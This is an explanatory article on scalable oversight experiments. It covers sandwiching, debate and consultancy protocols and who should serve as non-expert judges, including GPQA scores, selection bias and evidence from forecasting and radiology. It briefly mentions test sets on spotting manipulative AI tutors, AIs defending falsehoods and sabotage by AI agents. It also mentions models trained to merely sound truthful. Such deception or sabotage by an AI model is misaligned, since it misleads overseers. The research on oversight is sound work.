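# Who should play the non-expert? PhDs from other fields and laypeople as weak overseers in AI oversight experiments

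## What is a stand-in weak overseer, and why does it matter who plays the part?

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies methods for letting people, or weaker AI models, supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Testing such a method on people requires subjects who know less than the system they supervise. Researchers have used PhDs from other fields, skilled debaters who have not read the text under discussion, paid annotators and ordinary people recruited online. These groups have very different abilities, so a method that helps one may do little for another.

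Language models need oversight because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In their example, it stops working when a model writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could confidently call safe to run. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot separate true outputs from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as designing protocols with which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. A protocol here is a fixed procedure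 by which the supervisor gets help before giving a verdict.

Protocols for supervising AI systems are hard to test. If no human expert can answer a question, nobody can tell whether a supervisor using the protocol was right to approve the AI's answer. But when experts can check the answer, they could have supervised the system themselves.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way around this. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, started from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3's training text included a lot of medical writing, so it could plausibly be made to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could outperform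 some reference group of people at a particular task. Cotra's usual example of a reference group was workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs.

The proposal was to "sandwich" such a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and then to find out how the less capable group could reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. Cotra sketched three projects:

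- People who cannot code try to match the training that expert software engineers would give a coding model.
- People who know very little about economics or physics do the same for a model that answers long questions in that subject.
- People fluent in only one of two languages do it for a translation model.

Researchers could help the weaker group by using models to explain technical terms or summarise papers, by splitting a problem among many people, or by getting the model to explain itself in simpler terms. Cotra also expected that researchers would need to work out how to train the workers and how to separate their good judgments from their mistakes. *Confirmation bias* traces the idea back a little further, to a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell.

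### The sandwiching design, step by step

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into an explicit experimental design and tried it out on a small group of hired contractors.

1. The researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert.
2. The non-experts work with the model, using the protocol under test. They may take no help from the experts, and that includes anything the experts have already written.
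3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the model now does the task reliably.
4. Only then do the experts come in. They compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. The researchers revise the protocol and go round again.

In what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, the non-experts make repeated attempts until they are convinced. In the outer loop, researchers repeatedly revise the protocol in light of the experts' verdicts. Bowman and colleagues want a protocol good enough for the inner loop to succeed the first time without an expert to catch errors, because people would have to manage that way with a system beyond all experts. This is also why the non-experts may not use expert help. The experiment is supposed to simulate a lack of expert knowledge, and non-clinicians supervising a medical model would be borrowing that knowledge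 if they consulted the medical literature.

Few studies run the full design. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. Later work has largely kept the answer key. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, to save money and time. When an answer key replaces the experts and the model stays fixed, the non-experts are the main human part left in the experiment.

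The design also has an upper limit, because it needs people who outperform the model. Cotra considered what to do when there are none, using stock-picking as the example. Researchers could give hedge fund analysts and ordinary people the best available assistance and see whether the two groups train similar models, or they could wait a year and compare a model's predictions with actual prices. But Cotra mainly hoped that a technique that works in sandwiching experiments would keep working on models slightly more capable than the experts. The argument for this depends on similar tools having already worked in several domains and for people at several levels of capability, so success with a single kind of non-expert is only part of the evidence Cotra asked for.

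### How the judge gets help

The judge in an oversight experiment is the person or model that gives the verdict. Most experiments show the judge a question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and vary the protocol.

The baseline is unaided judging, in which the judge sees the question and the answers and chooses one. Kenton and colleagues call this direct question-answering, and other papers call the judge "naive". A protocol is worth using only if judges do better with it than they do unaided.

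In a chat with an assistant, the judge may ask an AI model anything. Bowman and colleagues regard this as the obvious starting point for research. A careful judge can ask the same question several times, check the answers for contradictions, and combine the consistent ones with common sense.

Debate is a more elaborate scheme, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) defined in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers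 that an expedited passport takes two weeks. At each turn the judge learns the one fact that matters next, so the judge doesn't have to survey everything there is to know about either place.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which makes plain what they require of the judge. Replace the human with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Working alone, *H* can settle only the problems in the complexity class P. If one agent may supply an answer *x* for *H* to check, the judge accepts when

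$$\exists x.\, H(q,x),$$

which covers the class NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the condition becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\, H(q,x,y),$$

and each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. *H* is weak but never makes a mistake on the small step it has to judge, whereas a person may well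 make one.

Experimenters usually assign the two debaters opposing answers, so one has to defend a wrong answer. The judge reads the transcript and, in some versions, asks the debaters questions.

In consultancy, there is no opponent. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for debate and as a worst case of RLHF, with one rater facing one expert who may be lying. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues caution that an adviser who is wrong half the time probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They therefore also test open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer it argues for, and credit the idea to Fabien Roger. They consider the chat set-up of Bowman and colleagues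 close to open consultancy.

The names do not specify every detail. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a debate has a proposer, who offers an answer, and a critic. Some judges see only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening, so that the experimenters can measure the value of the first objection separately from the value of the exchange that follows.

### What the studies measure

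Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. With two options, guessing gives 50%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calculates accuracy in consultancy by averaging the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the right answer and when the adviser argues for the wrong one. A judge who believes every adviser therefore scores exactly 50%. In open consultancy, the same judge would match the adviser's accuracy, which could be very high. A high score in open consultancy may therefore reflect a good adviser and reveal little about the judge.

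Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and the judge's record. A perfectly calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bands of confidence ten points wide and compare the average confidence in each band with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

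Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of verdicts in band *b* and *N* is the total. To encourage honest reports, they also ranked their judges by the score log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the session. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and a judge who says 50% scores −1 either way. Calibration matters for oversight because a judge who knows when they are unsure can pass the question to someone else.

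The third measure compares the help a protocol gives with the help it could have given:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{assisted accuracy} - \text{unassisted accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{unassisted accuracy}}$$

The fraction comes from Burns and colleagues, who devised it for experiments in which a weak model trains a strong one. Their three quantities are the performance of the weak model, of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and of the strong model trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the fraction this way. When it is applied to judges, 0 means the protocol added nothing, and 1 means it brought the judges up to expert level. The value is negative if the protocol misleads the judges.

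The pool, meaning the group from which a study recruits its judges and the filters it applies to them, affects this fraction through unassisted accuracy, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In an invented example where experts score 90%, Pool A rises from 50% to 70% with help and recovers half the gap, while Pool B rises from 65% to 75% and recovers 0.4 of it. Pool B's judges recover less of the gap even though they end up more accurate. For a pool that scores 85% unaided, the gap is only five points, so a chance swing of two points in assisted accuracy changes the fraction by 0.4.

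### Three ways to make a non-expert

A researcher can recruit people who have or are pursuing a PhD in a different field from the question's. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, used such people to check that outsiders could not answer its questions. A chemist given a genetics question lacks a geneticist's knowledge but may know some of the relevant material, since the two subjects overlap. The chemist can also read a technical paper, follow a calculation and notice when an explanation skips a step.

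A layperson has no advanced training in the question's field or a closely related one. Someone recruited through an online panel lacks the geneticist's knowledge and may also lack the chemist's research skills, though the panel may include nurses and engineers unless the researchers screen them out.

The remaining option is to take a capable person and withhold information or time. Khan and colleagues ask questions about short stories that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. They describe such judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable". Michael and colleagues also use short stories, and because these are fiction, general knowledge barely helps the judge. Bowman and colleagues limited time instead, giving participants five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* had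 already suggested both short deadlines and missing facts as easy ways to make people unable to do a task.

Blinding gives the experimenter unusual control. The judge starts out knowing almost nothing about the text, and similar people who have read it provide a good estimate of expert accuracy. But the debaters can supply the missing information. In both story experiments they can show the judge quotations that the software has verified, and the judge understands a quoted sentence as well as they do. Michael and colleagues note that an unlimited debate could reveal the entire story and close the gap, so their scoring penalizes judges for extra rounds. Showing a layperson every line of a derivation in quantum mechanics would not close the gap with an expert. Michael and colleagues concede that theirs is a limited notion of an expertise gap. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues added tasks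 in mathematics, logic and science, in which judges see everything the debaters see but are worse at the task.

All of these people count as non-experts, because the term describes only what a person lacks. Bowman and colleagues define their non-experts as people who understand the task but lack "some crucial skills or knowledge" needed to do it reliably. A geneticist who has not read a certain short story fits that definition, and so does a shop assistant taking an organic chemistry exam. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the term more broadly. It keeps the roles of the sandwiching design, but its non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software and cannot fully specify it or check the result. Unlike a judge choosing between two physics answers, that user is the authority on what the software is for.

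Two studies can therefore report the same result on whether debate helps non-experts, even if the people they tested had almost nothing in common. Cotra had listed the choice of judges, their training and their practice among the low-level details likely to affect how well an alignment approach works.

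## Do PhDs from other fields do better than laypeople on expert science questions?

The published scores of the two groups are close, but they are weak evidence that a doctorate in another field gives a judge no advantage. On the science benchmark GPQA, PhDs working outside their own field chose the right answer 34% of the time. Laypeople recruited online later scored 38% on some of the same questions. However, the laypeople were allowed to use AI tools and took about a tenth of the time, and GPQA's developers had picked those questions partly because the PhDs got them wrong.

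### How GPQA used PhDs as non-experts

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The team wanted questions that an outsider could not answer by searching the web. To check this, they gave each question to two other specialists in its field and to three people with expertise in a different field.

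*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) restates the results. The "highly skilled non-expert validators" were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes on a question. The specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised as their own. Some of the remaining disagreements probably come from faulty questions.

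With half an hour of searching, these PhDs therefore scored only nine points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. That leaves plenty of room for help to make a difference, which suits a test of an oversight protocol. The questions are much less suitable for comparing two groups of non-experts who work without help, because even people who know no science should trail the PhDs by only about nine points if they guess. The PhDs may be far better than laypeople at reading a paper or following a calculation, but their scores on this benchmark would barely show it.

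### The Diamond subset

Researchers mostly use a part of GPQA called Diamond, which has 198 questions. A question qualified if both specialists answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard of model scores, specifies that no more than one of the three non-experts was right. Rein and colleagues also included questions that one specialist had missed, if that specialist had made a clear mistake. Agreement among specialists suggests that a question has a sound answer, and failure among non-experts suggests that it is hard.

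The figures of 65% and 34% are for the questions before this selection, but they are often quoted alongside the Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, for instance, attaches them to "the most challenging 198 questions". The original specialists must have scored higher on Diamond, and the non-experts lower, because their answers decided which questions were included.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later dataset for oversight research, reuses 191 of the 198 Diamond questions but assumes a different kind of non-expert. It pairs the questions with flawed solutions, and its instructions told specialists to make the errors subtle enough to fool "someone with limited training in biology, chemistry, or physics", even if that person could look up formulas online and use a calculator. A chemist facing a biology question counted as a non-expert in GPQA but would not fit this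 description. The specialists had to imagine how such a reader would react, whereas Rein and colleagues had real people try the questions.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 96.3% on Diamond, the highest score listed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its main index in September for the same reason, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

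Sandwiching needs experts who outperform the model. Specialists scored 65% to 74% on the full question set, and although they would do better on Diamond, they may not beat a model that gets 96%. Researchers can still score judges against the answer key, but they would have to use an older or smaller model if they want real experts to outperform it.

### Laypeople on the same questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues mainly studied whether people and a model together can judge better than the model alone. They used a smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, including 146 from GPQA Diamond, had the model answer each question 20 times, and used its most frequent answer.

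Between November 2025 and February 2026, they also recruited 424 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They excluded four who failed attention checks, leaving 420. At least three people answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Xu and colleagues used 40% of the questions to tune their methods and reported accuracy on the rest. In the table below, "majority" is the accuracy of the most common answer among the people who saw a question.

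| Dataset | Task | Individual | Majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Big-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up online | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
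| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a manipulative AI tutor | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an AI that defends falsehoods | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The model did better on every dataset except Hidden Agenda, where the majority vote was slightly ahead. The majority vote was right on 49.9% of questions and the model on 68.9%, excluding SimpleQA Verified, which the model answered almost perfectly. Participants did particularly badly on SHADE-Arena. About two thirds of its transcripts contain sabotage, so a participant who called every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%.

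Xu and colleagues then tried combining the human and model answers, using the human answer only where the confidence ratings favoured it, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 85 of the 952 questions, and the system passed only nine of those to people because the model was usually confident about the others. On GPQA Diamond, always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 78.4%, so the laypeople knew or guessed some answers that the model missed.

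### With the model's help

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident, and they report results for 122 of these from eight of the datasets. In the first condition, 46 new participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On those 46 questions, accuracy rose by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that the model got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance, since participants adopted the model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. Both estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 5.8 to 29.0 points for the larger gain and −2.2 to 12.7 for the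 smaller, so the true gains may be closer together than the estimates.

Only 12 of the 122 questions came from GPQA Diamond, so the 17.4 points don't measure how much help laypeople get on expert science. On those 12, individual accuracy rose from 36.1% to 44.4%, which is three more correct answers out of 36, while majority-vote accuracy stayed at 50%.

In the other condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller tasks on average. It answered the ones it was confident about, gave the rest to a participant, and combined the answers. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts. On the 12 GPQA questions, however, the number that the majority vote got right fell from six to one. Most of these questions required satisfying several technical constraints at once, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum and its symmetry. Sometimes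 the model answered every task itself with at least 90% confidence and still got the question wrong. Xu and colleagues suspect that the participants lacked the necessary knowledge, and suggest recruiting specialists for such questions.

### Why 38% against 34% is not a fair contest

The first difficulty is that the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. GPQA's 34% is the accuracy of individual answers, so the comparable figure for laypeople is 38.3%. Their majority-vote accuracy of 44.3% is higher because it pools three people's answers. The 38.3% comes from 264 answers, three for each of 88 questions. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about six points either way, a range that includes 34%. The real margin is wider because the three answers to each question are not independent.

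These participants were also an unusual sample of the public. They came from a pre-qualified Prolific group called "Fact Checkers", whose members had experience evaluating AI models. Xu and colleagues also required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier jobs, fluent English and a desktop or laptop computer. None of these filters would exclude someone with a science degree, although the paper describes the participants as lay raters. Experienced fact checkers may well be better at looking things up than a random group of adults.

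A bigger problem is that participants could use the web and AI tools while working "unassisted". Xu and colleagues told them not to rely on AI exclusively and disabled copying and pasting, but a patient person can retype a question. By then, the best chatbots were very good at these questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scores 91.7% in the tests by Vals AI. Suppose participants had taken one answer in five from a model that is right 90% of the time and guessed the rest:

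$$0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.38$$

That reproduces the laypeople's score even if they had no scientific knowledge. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, and some participants surely reasoned their way to an answer. But a modest amount of permitted AI use would be enough to explain the whole result, even if no participants concealed any further use. A chatbot would have helped the PhDs of 2023 much less. GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, scores 30.6% on Diamond in Vals AI's tests.

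The order of the options was another flaw. GPQA's data file lists the correct answer first, and Xu and colleagues kept that order, so the correct answer to every GPQA question was Option 1. Anyone who chose the first option out of laziness was scored as correct. Xu and colleagues checked for this and found that participants chose Option 1 in 38.2% of their GPQA answers, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice datasets, which they interpreted as a sign of bias.

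That test can't separate bias from knowledge, because Option 1 was always correct on these questions, so people who knew the answer would also choose it. How often participants chose Option 1 on the other datasets gives little reason to suspect a general habit of picking the first option, although those datasets have different numbers of options. Participants also had little chance to notice the pattern, since 420 people gave only 513 GPQA answers in total. The flaw may therefore have had little effect on the results, but shuffling the options would have removed the doubt.

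The laypeople answered 18 questions in 53 minutes on average, or about three minutes per question, and the screen showed a red border after ten minutes on a question. GPQA's non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question. It would be remarkable if the laypeople really matched the PhDs in a tenth of the time and without a chatbot.

Finally, the two studies used different questions. Xu and colleagues left out questions with complicated formatting, such as large tables or long formulas, and the omitted questions may be harder than average. GPT-5-mini scored 68.2% on their 88 test questions, while Vals AI recorded 80.3% for it on all 198. Since one model's score can differ by 12 points between two tests that use GPQA Diamond, a four-point gap between two groups of people is weak evidence that one group does better.

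### What the selection does to the PhDs' score

Using the PhDs' score on the Diamond questions alone would make the comparison even less fair, because their answers helped to select those questions.

To see why, suppose that all of GPQA's questions are equally hard and that each of the three non-experts has a 34% chance of answering any of them correctly, independently of the others. The chances that none of the three is right, and that exactly one is, are

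$$P(0) = 0.66^3 \approx 0.287, \qquad P(1) = 3 \times 0.34 \times 0.66^2 \approx 0.444.$$

The Diamond rule keeps these questions and throws out those that two or three non-experts got right. Among the questions it keeps, the non-experts' accuracy is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.444}{0.287 + 0.444} \approx 0.20.$$

So a group that is right 34% of the time appears to be right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The rule has removed the questions the group did well on, so its score falls even though its ability hasn't changed and, in this example, the kept questions are no harder than the others. If three new PhDs with the same ability answered the kept questions, they would score 34%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Even three people who guessed every answer would appear to score about 17% on the kept questions, while three new guessers would score 25%.

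Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of the drop reflects harder questions. Suppose the non-experts can only guess at three quarters of the questions and are right 61% of the time on the other quarter. Their overall accuracy is still 34%. The rule now keeps 84% of the questions they guess at and only 34% of the easier ones, so the remaining set is harder. The original non-experts would appear to score 18% on it, and new ones would score 29%. In this example, about five points of the 16-point fall come from harder questions, and the other 11 come from scoring the original non-experts on the same answers that were used to select the questions.

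The specialists' half of the rule could have the opposite effect. If as many as 26% of the original questions were faulty, and non-experts matched the answer key on those only by luck, then their accuracy on the sound questions would have been about 37%. Filtering out faulty questions would therefore raise a new group's score. The net effect depends on how difficulty varies across the questions, which can't be worked out from the overall averages. A new group of PhDs might score around 30% on Diamond, or a little above 34%. Either would be far closer to the laypeople's 38% than 20% is.

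The same mistake can make a useless oversight protocol look effective. Suppose a researcher takes 20% as the unassisted accuracy of PhDs on Diamond, recruits new PhDs and gives them a protocol that does nothing. In the simple case above, they score 34%. If experts score 80%, the researcher would calculate that the protocol recovered 23% of the gap:

$$\frac{0.34 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} \approx 0.23$$

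### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study would collect new answers to the same questions from both groups, with the options in random order. It could use the specialists' answers to remove faulty questions, but it should not choose questions by whether PhDs from other fields got them wrong. Otherwise the PhDs' old scores would be biased downwards, and even if they answered again, the test would favour laypeople who know different things.

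Both groups would need the same tools. Since a current chatbot can answer nearly every Diamond question, a study of what people can do alone has to prevent participants from using one, which probably means supervised sessions. If the researchers allow an assistant, they should give everyone the same one and record what each person asks it.

The time limit should also be the same for both groups, and long enough for careful searching. Three minutes may be too short for a PhD's research skills to make a difference. Pay matters because it affects how long people keep trying. Rein and colleagues offered their non-experts large bonuses for correct answers, while Xu and colleagues paid £15 an hour. If only the PhDs can earn a bonus, the study will partly measure the effect of the bonus rather than the effect of having a PhD.

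Such a study would need about 400 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 34% and 25%, and many more to detect a smaller difference. It would also be worth testing both groups with and without an oversight protocol, such as debate. A PhD's ability to follow a technical argument is of little use on a bare multiple-choice question, but it could matter a great deal when two debaters argue about the answer.

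## Does expertise in one field help a person judge claims in another?

Expertise in another field often helps, but not on every kind of task. Political experts forecasting outside their speciality did about as well as the specialists and probably better than undergraduates. But doctors from other branches of medicine caught wrong advice about X-rays less often than radiologists did, and historians with PhDs trusted websites that professional fact checkers recognized as misleading.

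A PhD from another field might bring four things to judging. The first is facts and methods that the two fields share, such as the statistics that both chemists and geneticists use. The second is general research skill, such as being able to follow a technical argument. The third is search habits, which affect where the person looks for information and which sources they trust. The fourth is unwarranted confidence, because success in one field can lead people to overestimate what they know about another. Researchers have mostly studied these separately, and rarely by asking anyone to judge an AI's argument.

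### Political forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years testing political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He describes the project as a series of fairly small forecasting tournaments in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. The 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, made 28,000 predictions. Jason Collins explains in his review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

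Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance, when each happens a third of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

In Tetlock's forecasting study, experts answered questions both inside and outside their speciality, and he called those working outside it "dilettantes". According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, dilettantes forecast about as accurately as specialists, and specialists did better than undergraduates, who had read only short briefings. But the average forecaster barely beat random guessing and did much worse than good statistical models.

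The same people could be specialists on one question and dilettantes on another, so differences in intelligence or effort probably don't hide a large benefit of specialist knowledge. The undergraduates' lower scores are weaker evidence about the effect of training, because they also differed from the experts in age, experience and perhaps motivation. Still, the results fit the idea that general research skill and a broad knowledge of politics matter more for forecasting than detailed knowledge of one country.

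Tetlock's results are compatible with specialists knowing more about their subject. A specialist on Poland knows far more Polish history than a specialist on Brazil, but that history may be of little use in predicting the next election. On GPQA, where the questions have known answers, specialists scored nearly twice as high as PhDs from other fields. An oversight experiment needs questions like GPQA's, because there is no gap to recover when experts do no better than non-experts. Tetlock's forecasters also had no adviser to assess, so the tournaments are weak evidence of how well a dilettante would spot a bad argument.

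### Predicting the results of an experiment

Economists later compared a wider range of people on one task. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) first ran an experiment in which 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions, which offered different rewards or encouragement. For instance, one paid a cent for every 100 points, while another gave the money to the Red Cross.

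DellaVigna and Pope then told other people the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15. They measured accuracy in two ways. Absolute error is the average distance between a person's forecasts and the true scores. Rank-order correlation measures only how well the person ordered the 15 versions, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship. Someone whose forecasts are all 300 points too low has an absolute error of 300 but a rank-order correlation of 1.

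| Forecasters | Number | Average individual error (points) | Average individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Economics PhD students | 147 | 168 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

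By absolute error, the online workers did much worse than everyone else, and worse than random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200, which have an average error of 224. But they ranked the versions about as well as the academics did, and the average of their forecasts put the versions almost perfectly in order. Their main mistake was forecasting scores that were too low overall. A quarter of them predicted an average score at least 200 points below the true one, perhaps because the sliders started at the left.

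The academics were behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists. DellaVigna and Pope found no clear difference in accuracy between these fields. They also found that academics did no better on topics they had published on than on other topics, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about nine points. Like Tetlock's dilettantes, researchers from a neighbouring speciality did as well as those who had studied the topic.

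Choosing between two answers in a debate is a comparison, so it is more like ranking than predicting exact scores. Reporting 80% confidence requires a judgment about absolute levels. The results therefore suggest that laypeople might choose between answers nearly as well as academics but state their confidence less accurately. This is a large extrapolation, though, because ordinary experience helps much less with a question about gene regulation than with one about a boring, low-paid job. Everyone knows what such a job is like, and the online workers also knew the platform.

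DellaVigna and Pope found that a short test predicted online workers' forecasting accuracy better than their education did. The test was to forecast the score for one of the 15 versions, which paid four cents per 100 points. Forecasters already knew the scores for one cent (2,029) and ten cents (2,175), so they could work out that the answer, 2,132, lay in between. Academics missed it by 88 points on average and online workers by 265. People who came close also did better on the other 14 versions.

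DellaVigna and Pope used this answer, along with the time each person took, their confidence and a few other measures, to predict which 20% of each group would do best. The selected online workers had an average error of 189 on the remaining versions, close to the academics' 175. The selected students, who included undergraduates, MBA students and PhD students, had an average error of 148. Without the test question, the online workers selected by the same method had an average error of 225, still lower than the 272 for all online workers.

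### Checking an adviser's X-ray diagnosis

In medicine, researchers have tested neighbouring specialists on a task closer to oversight: deciding whether to accept advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The latter often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

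Each doctor reviewed eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Half the cases came with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the image. Gaube and colleagues told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although a radiologist had prepared all the advice.

Arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 3.4, though the radiologists' increase could be due to chance. Non-radiologists who had arrows and an "AI" label were right 86.8% of the time, close to the 88.0% accuracy of radiologists who had no arrows and believed the adviser was human. Radiologists who had both the arrows and the label were right 94.6% of the time.

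These figures are less encouraging than they look, because the advice was always correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so someone who accepted all of it without looking would have scored 100%. The equivalent in a consultancy experiment would be to test judges only when the adviser is arguing for the right answer. The arrows may have helped doctors see the problem or just made the advice more convincing. It is also unclear whether non-radiologists really gained more than radiologists, since the two gains differ by only 2.3 points and the published statistical models do not test that difference.

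In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment with the same cases, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors six cases with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Among the non-radiologists, 42% got both of the wrong-advice cases wrong and 17% got both right. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. The remaining doctors in each group got one of the two right, so non-radiologists overcame the wrong advice about 38% of the time and radiologists about 50%.

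Both groups did far better when the advice was correct, by 38 points for non-radiologists and 40 for radiologists. That puts their accuracy with correct advice at roughly 75% and 90%. Weighting correct and incorrect advice equally, as consultancy studies do, gives

$$\frac{75\% + 38\%}{2} \approx 57\%, \qquad \frac{90\% + 50\%}{2} = 70\%.$$

By this measure, the non-radiologists did only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by believing everything. But they had some sense of when they were wrong, since doctors in both groups were less confident in their incorrect diagnoses.

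Neither experiment included laypeople, so the results show what radiologists gain from specialist training but not what other doctors gain from general medical training. The doctors also could not ask questions and had no opposing adviser. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out the collapsed lung or broken rib they had missed.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

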